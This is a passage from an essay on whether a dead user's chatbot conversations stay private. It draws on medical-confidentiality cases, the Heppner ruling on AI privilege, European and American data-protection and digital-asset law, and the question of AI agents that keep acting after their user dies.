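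The rule might not keep Marian's illness from her son. During the 50 years, her *personal representative* (the executor or court-appointed administrator who settles her estate) can read her medical records and authorise others to read them. If her son is the executor, he can ask for the file. Relatives who helped with her care can also receive the relevant parts, unless the hospital knows that she objected. The rule covers health-care providers, insurers and their contractors, but generally not companies that offer ordinary chatbot accounts to the public. What Marian told her chatbot about her illness could therefore be subject to quite different rules from the same facts in her doctor's records.

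English law is less settled. 5RB's *Bluck v The Information Commissioner and Epsom St Helier University NHS Trust* summarises a case in which a mother asked for her dead daughter's hospital records. The hospital, which had admitted negligence and compensated the daughter's widower, refused to release them without his consent. The mother's lawyers argued that a duty has to be owed to somebody, that nobody could enforce the duty of secrecy after the daughter's death, and that disclosure could not harm the daughter. The Information Rights Tribunal ruled against the mother in 2007, holding that the duty rests on the confidant's conscience and that nobody needs to prove harm. It was also impressed by the practical point that any doctor could publish any dead patient's records for money if death ended the duty.

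Foskett (2008), in *Lewis v Secretary of State for Health & Anor*, found this reasoning persuasive, but because neither side argued that the duty ended at death, he held only that its survival was "arguable". Dr Nicholas Lewis kept the health records of about 30,000 former workers at the Aldermaston nuclear weapons site. An official inquiry wanted some of the records because hospitals had removed tissue from dead nuclear workers for analysis, possibly without asking the families. Lewis was willing to help but feared breaking his patients' confidence. The judge added that the more intimate the information, the longer the duty should last, and that in this case neither the passing decades nor a lack of living relatives would weaken it much.

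The European Court of Human Rights gave more weight to time in *Éditions Plon v. France* (2004). Doctors diagnosed President François Mitterrand with cancer a few months after his election in 1981, and he hid it for more than ten years while promising the public regular health bulletins. Barely ten days after he died in January 1996, his doctor, Claude Gubler, published a book about the deception. A French judge stopped its sale the next day, and that October another court made the ban permanent. The European court accepted the first ban but ruled against the second. By October the family's grief was less raw and the public's interest in the history of the presidency weighed more. The information was also no longer secret, since the publisher had sold 40,000 copies and the text was on the internet.

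Foskett cited this case for the idea that the obligation need not be permanent, but the European court did not go that far. The court stated that historical debate does not release doctors from their duty, and it left the award of damages in place. The justification for banning the book had weakened because everyone could already read its contents. A developer that had kept Marian's transcript private for ten years could not rely on the ruling to publish it.

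The French courts rejected the family's claim about Mitterrand's private life, holding that only the living can forbid such disclosures, but upheld the claim for breach of medical secrecy. The family could bring the second claim because Gubler had passed on the secrets and signed the publishing contract while Mitterrand was still alive. So in France a doctor's duty of secrecy outlasted the patient, even though a dead patient had no right to privacy that his heirs could enforce. This protection depends on who heard the secret, so it may not cover what Marian told a chatbot.

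### The Anne Sexton tapes

The psychiatrist Martin Orne treated the American poet Anne Sexton from 1956 to 1964. She forgot almost everything between sessions, so he began to tape them, and she listened to each recording and took notes. She killed herself in 1974. Years later Orne gave about 300 tapes to her biographer, Diane Middlebrook, with the agreement of Sexton's daughter and literary executor, Linda. The *New York Times* reported this on its front page in July 1991.

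Jeremy Lazarus, who chaired the American Psychiatric Association's ethics committee, said that only the patient could release such material and that the family's wishes did not matter "a whit". Orne (1991), in *The Sexton Tapes*, agreed that confidentiality survives death but argued that a patient's right to disclose survives too. By his account, he offered Sexton the tapes when he moved away in 1964, and she asked him to keep most of them and use them to help others. He also thought he needed the family's consent, because releasing the tapes would expose the family. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uncovering Secrets of a Very Public Poet* (1991), Orne and Sexton never discussed making the tapes public after her death, and she had signed nothing.

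*The Sexton Tapes* (Hughes, 1991), a magazine account, reports that other psychiatrists disagreed about the release. Carola Eisenberg of Harvard argued that permission to share tapes with students or other patients is much narrower than permission to publish, because nobody can control how readers use a book. Her Harvard colleague Alan Stone thought that if Orne was telling the truth, releasing the tapes was a judgement call but an ethical one. Sexton had written publicly about her breakdowns and affairs. She had also marked the papers she never wanted published, but not the therapy tapes she had in her possession.

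Eisenberg seems right about the permission Orne described. Sexton probably would have approved, as nearly everyone who knew her believed, but a psychiatrist with a more private patient could make the same claim and nobody could check it. Marian's developer would have even less to go on, because Marian published nothing and left no instructions.

Sexton's approval would not have answered every objection. Two of her nieces objected that the biography repeated what she had said in a trance about being molested by her father, their grandfather. Orne was virtually certain that the abuse never happened. A patient's decision to give up her own secrecy does not make it fair to publish her accusation against someone else. Marian's brother is in much the same position as Sexton's father.

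### What these duties rest on

A *promise* is the plainest ground for a duty of secrecy. A doctor's pledge covers everything a patient confides, but a chatbot's terms cover much less. Under the Anthropic privacy policy in force in early 2025, the company collected users' messages and Claude's replies, trained on them, and could disclose personal data to regulators or in connection with disputes. Even a promise this limited is binding, and it doesn't allow an employee to read a dead user's messages aloud at lunch. A bigger weakness is that companies can rewrite their terms without answering to a professional body, as Robbins points out in *Against an AI Privilege*. A dead user can't leave over new terms as a living one can, so it seems fair to hold the company to the terms that applied when she last used the service.

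*Dependence* is another. France's highest court has said that medical secrecy protects what people have to entrust to certain professionals. Foster could not get useful legal advice without telling Hamilton what had happened. Nobody has to tell a chatbot anything, and Marian's doctors presumably knew about her illness already. But Robbins, a law professor who opposes an AI privilege, concedes that some people talk to chatbots because therapy costs too much, carries a stigma or is unavailable. These people do depend on the chatbot, even if the company never agreed to act as their therapist.

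The courts relied most on the *public value of candour*, the benefit to everyone when living people can speak freely. Robbins doubts that this argument does much to support a privilege for chatbot users, since they already confide sensitive things without one. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, instead expects people to hold back from seeking help if their chats lack protection. Robbins is right that nobody has shown a privilege would make people more candid. But present behaviour is weak evidence for his side, because many users may assume that their chats are secret and might stop confiding if they learned otherwise from a news story about a dead user's transcript.

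### Are conversations with a chatbot privileged?

Bradley Heppner, a financial executive charged with defrauding investors, had used Claude to work out how he might defend himself after learning that he was a target of the investigation. FBI agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording those exchanges. His lawyers argued that the documents were privileged, but Rakoff (2026) ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that they were not. This appeared to be the first American ruling on the question.

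The judge reasoned that Claude is not an attorney and that privilege requires "a trusting human relationship", a phrase he took from Robbins. Heppner also could not reasonably expect confidentiality from a company whose privacy policy reserved the right to share his data. Finally, Heppner had not gone to Claude for legal advice in the relevant sense, though the judge found this a closer question and said the answer might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude. For similar reasons, Heppner could not rely on the separate *work-product* rule, which protects material prepared for litigation.

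In *Warner v. Gilbarco* and *Morgan v. V2X*, other courts protected material that people without lawyers had prepared with AI for their own cases, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege*. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes that *Heppner* also did not decide whether a non-public tool or a different privacy policy would change the result. None of these decisions creates a general privilege for conversations with a chatbot.

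Heppner was alive, so Rakoff had no reason to consider death. But under his reasoning, *Swidler & Berlin* would not protect most dead users, because it preserves a privilege the client already had, and Marian probably never had one. If her children fought over her will, a court could order the developer to produce the relevant parts of her transcript.

The developer still owes her some confidentiality, even if her chats are not privileged. A personal letter is not privileged either, but a postal worker may not open it and share its contents. EFF argues that police need a warrant to get chat logs, as they do for emails, and the agents who searched Heppner's home had one. The policy Rakoff relied on warned users about disclosure to regulators and in litigation, which does not cover disclosure to a curious son.

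### Proposals to protect the conversations

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called for an "AI privilege". In *AI privilege and ChatGPT encryption*, Barczentewicz quotes him as wanting conversations with an AI doctor or lawyer to be as protected as those with a human one. In Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch*, the privacy scholar Peter Swire suggests exploring a narrower privilege that applies only where the chatbot clearly announces that it is acting as a doctor or lawyer. Swire's version would not cover Marian's conversations if she used a general chatbot that made no such announcement.

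A broad privilege could let people hide embarrassing documents from a court by running them through a chatbot. The International Center for Law & Economics adds that it would be hard to justify keeping chats from judges while the company can read them for training or advertising. It suggests that a credible privilege might require systems in which the provider cannot read the conversations, and that such systems would protect users even if no court recognised the privilege.

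Lawmakers would also have to decide who may invoke the privilege, which could determine whether it protects a dead user at all. Foster's notes stayed secret because Hamilton was there to object. If only the user can object, Marian's privilege would be useless unless her personal representative knew about the chats. If the company can object for her, it could also use her privilege to protect itself. Suppose a family sued a developer, claiming that its chatbot had encouraged someone's suicide. The transcript would be the main evidence, and the company would have a strong incentive to withhold it by citing the dead user's privacy. Robbins warns more generally that an AI privilege would mostly shield companies from scrutiny.

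The American law professor Jack Balkin argues that businesses that gather intimate data from people who must trust them are *information fiduciaries*. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, has to act in another person's interests and not exploit their trust. This duty would cover uses of data that a privilege does not, because a company could betray Marian outside court. The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, who may profit from the same uses that harm users. This is a serious objection to a vague duty of loyalty, but it is much weaker against a specific rule such as "do not disclose a dead user's conversations without authority", which a profitable company can obey.

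Robbins also favours specific legislation that would limit how long companies keep sensitive conversations and what else they do with them, bar companies from training on them unless users opt in, and let judges supervise access in serious cases. Such legislation would need to state whether its rules continue to apply after a user dies, since most data-protection statutes cover only the living.

### The model or its developer

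One argument for giving the model a duty of its own is that we already hold companies to obligations, although they have no feelings, because they can follow rules, respond to reasons and change what they do. A model can do some of this too. It can recognise that a user has told it something in confidence, explain why that matters and decline to repeat it. Another argument is that someone who invites a confidence usually takes on some responsibility for it. Marian addressed her words to the model, and its sympathetic replies may have encouraged her to go on.

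Robbins replies that an AI system takes no oath, holds no licence and cannot be sanctioned. A lawyer who betrays a client can lose her livelihood, and a company can pay damages, but a model has nothing to lose. By the time Marian's son asks his question, the developer may also have retired the model she talked to and given its stored memory of her to a newer one. Any duty the old model had would then have ended with the upgrade, unless the developer passed it on to the new one.

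These points count strongly against relying on the model in law. The model might still have a moral duty, since people can have duties that nobody enforces, but saying that it has one is risky. In October 2026 Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). A developer whose chatbot revealed Marian's illness might blame the model, as though someone else had trained and deployed it.

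The French medical code, which the European Court of Human Rights sets out, sensibly requires doctors to make sure that the people who assist them know about professional secrecy and observe it. If a nurse gossips about a patient and the doctor never told her the rule, both have done wrong. A developer could likewise be responsible for training its model to keep dead users' secrets, and answerable when the model fails to keep them. Whether the model has also done wrong can then stay an open question, because what Marian is owed doesn't depend on the answer.

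### When an AI agent keeps working after the user dies

Keeping a secret mostly requires doing nothing. An AI *agent*, a system that carries out tasks such as paying bills or answering email, raises a different problem because it may keep acting in a dead person's name.

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, a human agent loses the authority to act once he has notice that the person he acts for has died. But his duty not to misuse that person's confidential information continues after the relationship ends. An estate agent who learns that his client has died must stop trying to sell her house, and still may not tell the neighbours why she was selling.

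These rules do not apply directly to software because, as Robbins points out, the law counts only persons as agents. But the reason behind them still applies. Marian could have corrected or dismissed her agent at any time while she was alive. After her death, nobody can do that until her personal representative takes over.

Suppose Marian had set up an AI agent to pay her bills, book her hospital appointments and answer routine email. If it pays the electricity company a week after her death, it does no harm and may save her children some trouble. American banking law similarly lets a bank honour a dead customer's cheques until it learns of the death, and usually for ten days after the date of death even if it knows. But if the agent sends a cheerful reply to an email from her brother, he may believe that she is alive and has forgiven him.

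The agent may have no way of knowing that she has died, and its activity makes the account look as if someone is still using it. A developer could reduce the risk by having agents pause tasks that the user has not confirmed for some time, starting with any that send messages in her name. Her personal representative would then need to know which tasks were running to cancel them or take them over. But if the list included a monthly booking at a cancer clinic, her son would learn much of what she had hidden. The developer could let him cancel the booking without giving him access to the conversation in which she explained why she needed it.

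## Does privacy law protect a dead user's conversations?

Doctors and lawyers owe secrecy because of their work, but data-protection law applies to almost any company that holds information about people. It can therefore bind a developer that never agreed to keep a user's secrets. If Marian lived in Europe, she could have demanded a copy of her transcript, had it corrected or erased, or objected to some uses of it. The developer would also have needed a legal ground, such as her consent, for keeping and using it.

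Marian lost these rights when she died. They came from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Under recital 27, one of its introductory paragraphs, the GDPR "does not apply to the personal data of deceased persons", though member states may make their own rules about such data. Her heirs could continue a case she had already brought, as Ciani Sciolla and Pagallo (2025) explain in *No Peace After Death?*, but they could not use her GDPR rights to start a new one.

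A developer may therefore have more freedom once it learns that a user has died. According to *Our Data After Us* (2025), a report by the French data-protection regulator CNIL, a group of European regulators pointed out in 2007 that the dead keep some indirect protection while the company doesn't know about the death. The company will presumably keep treating the account as a living person's. If Marian's daughter reports the death, she may remove some of her mother's protection.

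### What European countries have added

Erdos (2020) found in *Dead Ringers?* that countries with almost half the population of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) give the dead some direct protection. The law firm White & Case lists fourteen others, including Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, that have added no protection for the dead to the GDPR. The table shows the main approaches as CNIL described them in October 2025 and applies each to Marian, who died in 2026 and left no instructions.

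| Country | Rule after death | Effect on Marian's transcript |
|---|---|---|
| France | Heirs may see data that helps settle the estate, receive files akin to family memories, close accounts and object to further use | Her son would have to show that the estate needs the transcript or that it resembles a family memento |
| Italy | The dead person's representative, and others with a legitimate interest or good family reasons, may exercise her GDPR rights | Her son could probably ask for a copy, and her daughter could ask for deletion |
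| Spain | Heirs and relatives may see, correct or delete the data | Much the same as in Italy |
| Slovenia | Companies must give the data to a partner, child, parent or heir who asks | The developer would normally have to give it to her son |
| Denmark | The GDPR applies for ten more years | The developer needs a legal ground for using it until 2036 |
| Estonia | Protection lasts ten years, or twenty if the person died as a minor, and heirs may consent to uses | The same as in Denmark, except that her children could agree to a use on her behalf |
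| Ireland | Companies must still keep the data secure | The developer must guard it against hackers but may be free to release it |
| Netherlands, United Kingdom | No specific rule | Data-protection law gives it no direct protection |

Italy, Spain and Slovenia mostly pass a dead person's rights to her family. That suits the people who contact CNIL, which received a few calls a month about the dead in 2024, mostly from relatives who wanted to close an account or remove something from the internet. But Marian was hiding her illness from her family, so the rule doesn't suit her. An Italian court has accepted a widow's wish to pass on her husband's memory to their young daughters as a sufficient family reason to open his cloud storage. Marian's son could make a similar case for reading about her last two years.

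All three countries let people forbid this while they are alive. In Italy the ban must be made in writing to the company, and it cannot stop others from exercising property rights that arise from the death or from defending their interests in court. Spain similarly lets heirs see data about the estate's property despite a ban. Users in Spain can also name a person or an institution to have access, so Marian could have chosen a friend there who already knew about the illness.

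France puts the most emphasis on the user's own instructions. Under article 85 of its data-protection act, people can say whether a company should keep, erase or pass on their data after they die. They can leave instructions with a particular company, or general instructions covering all their data with a trusted third party. But the government never issued the decrees needed to set up a central register for the general instructions. People can still leave them with a notary, but a developer in California has no obvious way to find out that they exist. Nine years after the law passed, CNIL concedes that few people know about it.

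Denmark and Estonia do more for users who never left instructions, because the company has duties even if no relative asks for anything. According to guidance from the University of Tartu, the usual data-protection principles apply during Estonia's fixed term, including the need for a legal ground. Ciani Sciolla and Pagallo complain that Italian law, by contrast, is only reactive. Relatives can object to a use after they discover it, but the company does not have to ask them first. Medical researchers can use a dead person's data without anyone's consent if suitable safeguards are in place.

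The weakness of a fixed term is that all of this protection ends on one day. Marian's illness does not become less private on the tenth anniversary of her death, when her children will probably still be alive.

An Irish case shows how little a narrow privacy law can do for the dead. *Case Studies Access Request Complaints*, from the country's Data Protection Commission, describes a person who asked how to get the medical records of a sibling who had died in infancy, since both parents were also dead. The Commission answered that the GDPR does not cover the dead, but that the organisation holding the records could choose to release them. It would be hard to object if the organisation agreed to such a sympathetic request, but the same freedom would let a developer decide for itself whether Marian's son has a good enough reason.

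### Rules in China, India and Canada

China's approach resembles Spain's. Article 49 of its Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, lets close relatives see, copy, correct or delete a dead person's information for their own legitimate interests, unless the person arranged otherwise.

Section 14 of India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 instead lets people nominate anyone they choose to exercise their rights after they die. Under the timetable the government published in November 2025, the section takes effect in May 2027. If Marian had nominated nobody, this section would give her children no power over the transcript.

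Canada's federal privacy act for businesses allows a company to disclose personal information without consent once 20 years have passed since the person's death or 100 years since the record was created, whichever comes first. The company could still choose to keep an old transcript secret.

### The American rule and its exceptions

In the 1890s a women's group planned to show a statue of the philanthropist Mary Hamilton Schuyler at the Chicago world's fair, beside one of the suffragist Susan B. Anthony. Schuyler's stepson sued, claiming she had been a private woman who would have hated the idea. New York's highest court ruled against him in 1895, holding that her right of privacy, if she had one, ended when she died. American judges and textbooks have repeated the rule ever since. The usual reason given is that privacy protects people's feelings, which the dead no longer have.

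Allen and Rothman (2024) argue in *Postmortem Privacy* that it was never accurate to say privacy rights end at death under American law, and that saying so is now quite misleading. In 1912 a Kentucky court let the parents of dead conjoined twins sue a photographer who had taken extra pictures of the bodies for himself. In 2004 the U.S. Supreme Court blocked the release of photographs of Vincent Foster's body because publishing them could invade his family's privacy. The Court had protected his lawyer's notes six years earlier. Vanessa Bryant recovered about $30 million over photographs from the helicopter crash that killed her husband, the basketball player Kobe Bryant, and their daughter.

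Legislatures have also made exceptions, but not very consistently. Tax information stays confidential after death. Census answers stay closed for 72 years after collection, even if the person dies during that time. Parents control a student's school records for the rest of their lives if she dies at 17, but the protection lapses if she dies at 18. Allen and Rothman find no good reason for that difference, since disclosure could distress her family just as much in either case. The 50-year rule for medical records is another exception.

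These exceptions would probably not help Marian. In most of the successful lawsuits, relatives complained about an injury to themselves, and the cases usually concerned pictures of a body. A transcript consists of words, and a California court that let a family sue over photographs of their daughter's corpse also stated that relatives have no right of privacy in written descriptions of a death. Courts have sometimes protected words, including a suicide note to a wife and the emergency calls of people trapped in the World Trade Center, but they did so to spare the families, so none of these cases gives Marian a claim against her own son.

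Florida comes closer to recognising a right that belongs to the dead person. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the right to privacy in Florida's constitution continues after death "in any circumstance". Emma Weaver brought the case on behalf of her dead husband. IAPP cautions that the decision may be an outlier. The decision also concerns a right against intrusion by the government, so a private developer could argue that it has no obligation to Marian under that right.

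Because the law offers so little general protection, the developer's terms often determine whether a dead user's conversations stay private. Edwards and Harbinja (2013) noted in *Protecting Post-Mortem Privacy* that continental European legal systems have traditionally shown more respect for the honour and privacy of the dead than Britain or the United States. But most large internet companies are American and apply their own contracts to users everywhere, so in practice French law may protect a user in Paris less than she would expect.

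### The people Marian talked about

Much of Marian's transcript is about living people, who keep their rights. The GDPR does not cover purely personal or household activity, so Marian did not need permission to complain about her brother to a chatbot. But under recital 18, this exemption does not extend to companies that provide the means for such activity. The developer therefore has duties to her brother, even if he has never used its product.

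Marian's brother can be protected even if she never typed his name. Under recital 26, a person is identifiable if someone could single him out by means they are reasonably likely to use. If the account is in Marian's full name and she had only one brother, the words "my brother" may be enough to identify him. He would lose this protection only if the developer made the text truly anonymous, which is difficult when it describes a family quarrel in detail.

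Her brother could ask the developer what it holds about him and ask it to correct or delete some of it. He would first have to learn that the record exists, and nobody has told him. The developer would then have to search two years of chats for the passages about him. Even then, he could have the passages about the quarrel deleted but not those about the illness, because those are not about him.

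His rights might expose Marian. If he asks for a copy of what she wrote about him, he may learn things she told the chatbot because she could not tell him, and she can no longer object. Her son could try the same thing. A sentence such as "I don't want my son to know I'm ill" is about him as well as her. Even if he had no right to his mother's data, he could argue that this sentence, which contains exactly what he wants to know, is his own data.

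The overlap is even greater when a disease is inherited. The European regulators' 2007 opinion, as CNIL recounts it, gives the example of a dead person with haemophilia. The gene is on the X chromosome, so the diagnosis can reveal that a living child has the disease too. If Marian's illness was hereditary, her children have a serious interest in the diagnosis, though not in everything she said about it.

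Erdos thinks the case for protecting the living in this indirect way is overwhelming, but he warns against taking it too far. Almost any fact about one person also relates to the people around her. If every such fact counts as the personal data of everyone it relates to, it becomes hard to say whose data anything is, even when they are all alive.

American law gives Marian's brother a less certain claim. In a similar case, a federal appeals court let a husband sue a county over the release of what his dead wife had written about him in her diary, but that was a constitutional claim against a public body. Against a private company, Marian's brother would probably have to rely on the tort of publicising private facts. That tort generally requires disclosure to the public at large, so showing the transcript to one nephew would not be enough. Allen and Rothman propose protecting living people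 who appear in a dead person's records for at least the rest of their lives. Under that rule, the developer might have to keep the passages about the quarrel private for decades after it could release those about the illness.

### Harbinja's argument from autonomy

A law that protected only the living people in the transcript would not protect Marian's main secret. Edina Harbinja argues that the law should also protect the dead person's choices.

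Harbinja argues from autonomy, people's ability to run their own lives. Privacy matters to autonomy because it lets people decide who knows what about them. She concludes that people should have the same kind of power over their personal information after death as a will gives them over their property. It would be strange if Marian could decide who gets her furniture but not who reads about her illness. Conti, in *Post-Mortem Data Protection in the Digital Age*, argues similarly from "informational self-determination", the idea that people should control what others do with information about them, and considers data-protection law particularly suitable for protecting it after death.

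Harbinja's argument is persuasive for someone who left instructions, but the comparison with wills works less well for someone who didn't. When people die without a will, the law usually gives their property to their closest relatives. If it treated secrets the same way, Marian's would go to her children. The argument therefore needs a different default for private information, and autonomy alone doesn't provide one, because Marian made no choice for the law to respect.

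Allen and Rothman are wary of the claim that the law can serve a dead person's autonomy. Nobody can ask her what she wants now, and what she said earlier may not fit a technology she had never heard of. Like Partridge, they prefer to rely on the interests of living people. But they reach a similar practical conclusion about people who leave instructions. They think a dead person's wishes about privacy deserve more deference than her wishes about property, since keeping her secrets does not leave a house empty or a field unused.

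### Objections to protecting the dead

A right to post-mortem privacy could stop people from telling the truth about the dead. Allen and Rothman worry that families would use it to hide a dead relative's racism or sexual abuse of children. Families already use other laws for similar purposes. The woman whose false accusation led to the murder of the Black teenager Emmett Till gave her unpublished memoir to a university on condition that it stay sealed until 2038. Her family has used copyright to prevent its publication.

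This is a good objection to a rule that would bind everyone who knew the dead person, but it is much weaker against a rule for developers. If Marian's brother wants to write a book about their quarrel, he can write it from memory even if the developer stays silent. A politician who had confessed a crime to a chatbot would be a harder case, but a court could order disclosure without giving every journalist access to every dead user's chats.

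Historians have a longer-term objection to privacy protection, because private papers are often the best evidence of how ordinary people lived. A time limit would address most of that objection. German courts, for example, have protected a dead person's commercial interests for up to ten years and their dignity for up to thirty, with the protection weakening as memories fade. Allen and Rothman similarly want the length of protection to depend on its purpose. They also quote the legal scholar Eva Subotnik, who points out that an author who doubts she can protect her privacy may destroy her papers. Marian could have deleted her chats in a few seconds. If she had expected strangers to read them soon after her death, she might have done so, and historians would never have been able to study them.

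Protecting the dead would also cost money. A developer that must follow special rules for dead users has to find out which of its users have died. This is conceivable in France, where the national statistics office publishes a monthly file of deaths and a public search engine covers about 27 million deaths since 1970. Matching these records to chatbot accounts would still be difficult, especially if users signed up with only an email address. A developer with users all over Europe would also have to apply a different rule in each country, though Ciani Sciolla and Pagallo suggest that this might lead companies to adopt the strictest rule everywhere.

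But ending protection at death has drawbacks too. De Miguel Beriain and colleagues argue that very different rules for the living and the dead could make research harder, because researchers often hold data about both. The easiest rule for a developer may be to keep treating a dead user's transcripts like a living user's, because it would not need to know about the death until somebody made a request. Under retention rules like OpenAI's, though, the developer might then keep the chats forever.

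The hardest problem is who would enforce the right. Schuyler's stepson claimed to be defending her wishes, but under cross-examination he seemed to know little about her public work. She had founded a school to train women as professional artists, and people who knew her thought she would have welcomed the statue. When the musician Prince died without a will, relatives he wasn't close to took over his estate and made decisions that went against his stated views. Allen and Rothman would require heirs to give clear and convincing evidence of what the dead person wanted, and would let people choose a friend to represent them instead.

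Marian chose nobody, so the person most likely to enforce her privacy is her son or her daughter. Both want to use the transcript, so neither has much reason to stop the other, and her brother may never hear about it. Allen and Rothman suggest rules that would not need anyone to represent the dead, such as a fixed period during which nobody may release a dead person's health information. A data-protection authority could check whether developers obey such a rule, as it already does for living users, and could fine a company even if the whole family was happy with its conduct.

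## Do the conversations pass to the user's heirs?

Marian's son could also claim the transcript as an heir. If Marian had written about her illness in a notebook, her children would have inherited the notebook, and her son could argue that the only difference is where she wrote.

### Four things an heir might want

*Copyright* lets its owner control who copies a text. Marian probably owned the copyright in most of what she typed, and it would pass to her heirs, because in the United States and Europe copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death. The chatbot's replies may have no copyright, because American law requires a human author. But copyright doesn't entitle its owner to receive a copy of the text. In 1987 an American court stopped a biographer from quoting letters by the novelist J. D. Salinger, but the university libraries that owned the letters kept them and could still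 let people read them.

The *contract* is the developer's agreement to provide the service. Some contracts, such as many leases, continue after a death, while others, such as an agreement to paint a portrait, end because they depend on one person. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict users from transferring their rights under the contract. This restriction may not cover inheritance, since a user who dies hasn't transferred anything.

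The *account* is the login and everything it lets a person do. Whoever took over Marian's account could keep chatting in her name or ask the system what it remembers about her. Both companies forbid users from letting anyone else use their accounts.

Her son mainly wants *access to the stored text*, which means getting a copy of it.

Under OpenAI's terms, users keep the rights to what they submit and own the replies. Anthropic's terms give users whatever rights Anthropic has in Claude's replies. These clauses settle ownership only between the user and the company, and they don't require the company to deliver the words to anybody. Marian could have downloaded her chats while she was alive, but only with her login. The technology site veda.ng says that OpenAI's clause "does not give a widow a download button", and that OpenAI has refused to hand over a dead man's full chat history to an estate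 that relied on that clause.

Marian's children can own the copyright in her words without owning the developer's copy of the transcript. That copy is on the developer's own computers, and the contract permits the developer to store it. A coat she had left in a theatre cloakroom would be different, because there is only one coat and the theatre has no right to keep it. Her children could collect it, since owners can normally demand their things back from whoever is holding them.

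### The American order of priority

Most American states deal with this problem through the *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* (2015), a model statute that the Uniform Law Commission drafted for states to adopt if they choose. According to 2025 counts cited by veda.ng, 48 states and Washington, DC, had enacted some version of the commission's model legislation on digital assets.

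The commission's original act of 2014 let personal representatives "access, delete, preserve, and distribute digital assets as appropriate", as Kreiczer-Levy and Donyets-Kedar (2019) recount in *Better Left Forgotten*. Technology companies and privacy groups objected. NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, proposed a rival bill under which a representative would need a court order and could ask only for material from the last year of the user's life. The commission then revised its act to give priority to the user's own choices, in this order:

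1. *The company's own tool.* This is a setting, separate from the terms of service, in which users can say who may or may not have their data. If users can change their choice at any time, it overrides even a will.
2. *A will, trust, power of attorney or other record.* This applies if the company has no such tool or the user never used it.
3. *The terms of service.* These apply if the user left no instructions. A clause that the user accepted just by signing up cannot override the tool or the will.
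4. *The act's default rules.* These apply if the terms don't deal with the question.

The default rules distinguish the *content* of electronic communications from a *catalogue* of them. An email catalogue shows whom the dead person corresponded with, at what address and when. A personal representative can get the catalogue unless the user prohibited it, but can get the content only if the user consented or a court orders its release.

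The representative can access most other digital records by default. The Uniform Law Commission gives the example of someone whose will doesn't mention digital assets. Her representative can get her electronic bank statements and the photos she stored online, but only the catalogue of her email.

The representative sends the company a written request, a death certificate and proof of appointment, plus evidence of the user's consent if the request is for content. The company may require a court finding that, for example, the user consented or the estate reasonably needs the material. It can choose whether to give access to the account or provide a copy, and may charge a reasonable fee. It doesn't have to disclose anything the user deleted, even if the material is recoverable. Relatives therefore could not use the act to make OpenAI hand over the deleted chats it had to preserve for the New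 York Times lawsuit.

### What Marian's son would get

Suppose Marian lived in a state with the standard act. Her son can use it only if he is her personal representative, because the act gives relatives no rights simply as relatives. He would then go through the list in order. According to veda.ng's 2026 review of their procedures, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had anything like the legacy contacts that Apple and Facebook offer. Marian left no will or other instructions, so if her developer's terms don't cover a user's death, the default rules apply.

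If her chats count as the content of communications, the son gets only the catalogue. The commission designed the catalogue for correspondence between people, and it works oddly here because every entry would show the same correspondent, the developer's system, with a date and time. Still, if his mother's first long conversation took place on the night of a hospital appointment, he could guess that this was when she found out.

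Chatbots also commonly give each conversation a title, such as "Side effects of chemotherapy". These titles should count as content because they reveal what the conversations were about. If a developer had sent the son a list of them as a catalogue, he would have learned much of what Marian was hiding.

He could ask a court for the rest. A judge might agree that he needs the chats to settle the estate if Marian had discussed a debt that nobody else can explain, but his wish to know why she didn't tell him about her illness has nothing to do with that. The act also limits a representative's authority to his official duties and requires him to keep what he learns confidential. The duty of confidentiality would restrain him from telling the neighbours about her illness, but he was the person Marian was hiding it from.

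The position changes if she had downloaded her chats to her laptop, because a representative who is responsible for the laptop may read whatever is stored on it. Her son could therefore read a conversation on the laptop even if he could not get access to it on the developer's servers.

### The federal limit on disclosure

State law operates alongside the federal Stored Communications Act of 1986, which prohibits companies that offer communication or storage services to the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of users' communications. Under the exceptions in the U.S. Code, a provider "may divulge" the contents to the intended recipient or that person's agent, or "with the lawful consent" of the sender or the recipient. A company that knowingly breaks the rule may have to pay damages, so it has good reason to refuse relatives when it is unsure whether disclosure is allowed.

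There is no exception for a subpoena in a private lawsuit. In 2012, the parents of a young woman who had died in a fall from a twelfth floor tried to subpoena her Facebook records because they disputed the police's conclusion that she had killed herself. A federal judge blocked the subpoena but said Facebook was free to conclude on its own that the parents could consent on her behalf.

The leading case on whether survivors can give this consent began after John Ajemian died in 2006, leaving no will and no instructions about his Yahoo email account. His brother and sister became the personal representatives of his estate and asked for his messages. Yahoo gave them a list of senders, recipients and times after they obtained a court order, but it refused to provide the messages. It argued that federal law prohibited it from disclosing them and that its terms of service allowed it to refuse anyway.

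The highest court in Massachusetts ruled on the case eleven years after John's death. In *Marianne Ajemian, coadministrator, & another vs. Yahoo!, Inc*, Lenk (2017), writing for the majority, rejected the siblings' argument that they were his agents, because an agent acts under the control of the person he represents and the siblings acted under the control of a court. But she accepted that they could give lawful consent in his place. Personal representatives already give such consent for health records, and can waive the privilege that protects what a dead person told a lawyer or psychotherapist. Lenk also thought Congress would have made it clear if it had wanted to deny representatives access to a whole class of a dead person's property.

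The ruling allowed Yahoo to release the emails but did not require it to. The court sent the case back for a judge to decide whether Yahoo's terms were a binding contract, since Yahoo had not shown that John ever saw or accepted them. Chief Justice Gants would have ordered Yahoo to hand over the emails immediately. He noted that Yahoo's terms disclaimed any ownership of users' content, and he thought it unfair to make an estate pay for more litigation when the cost was a "financial pinprick" to Yahoo.

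Gants's reasoning would help Marian's children, since OpenAI and Anthropic also leave ownership with the user. But Yahoo did not dispute on appeal that the emails would belong to the estate if the company's terms didn't apply. A developer that did dispute this might persuade a court that a transcript on its servers is not the estate's property.

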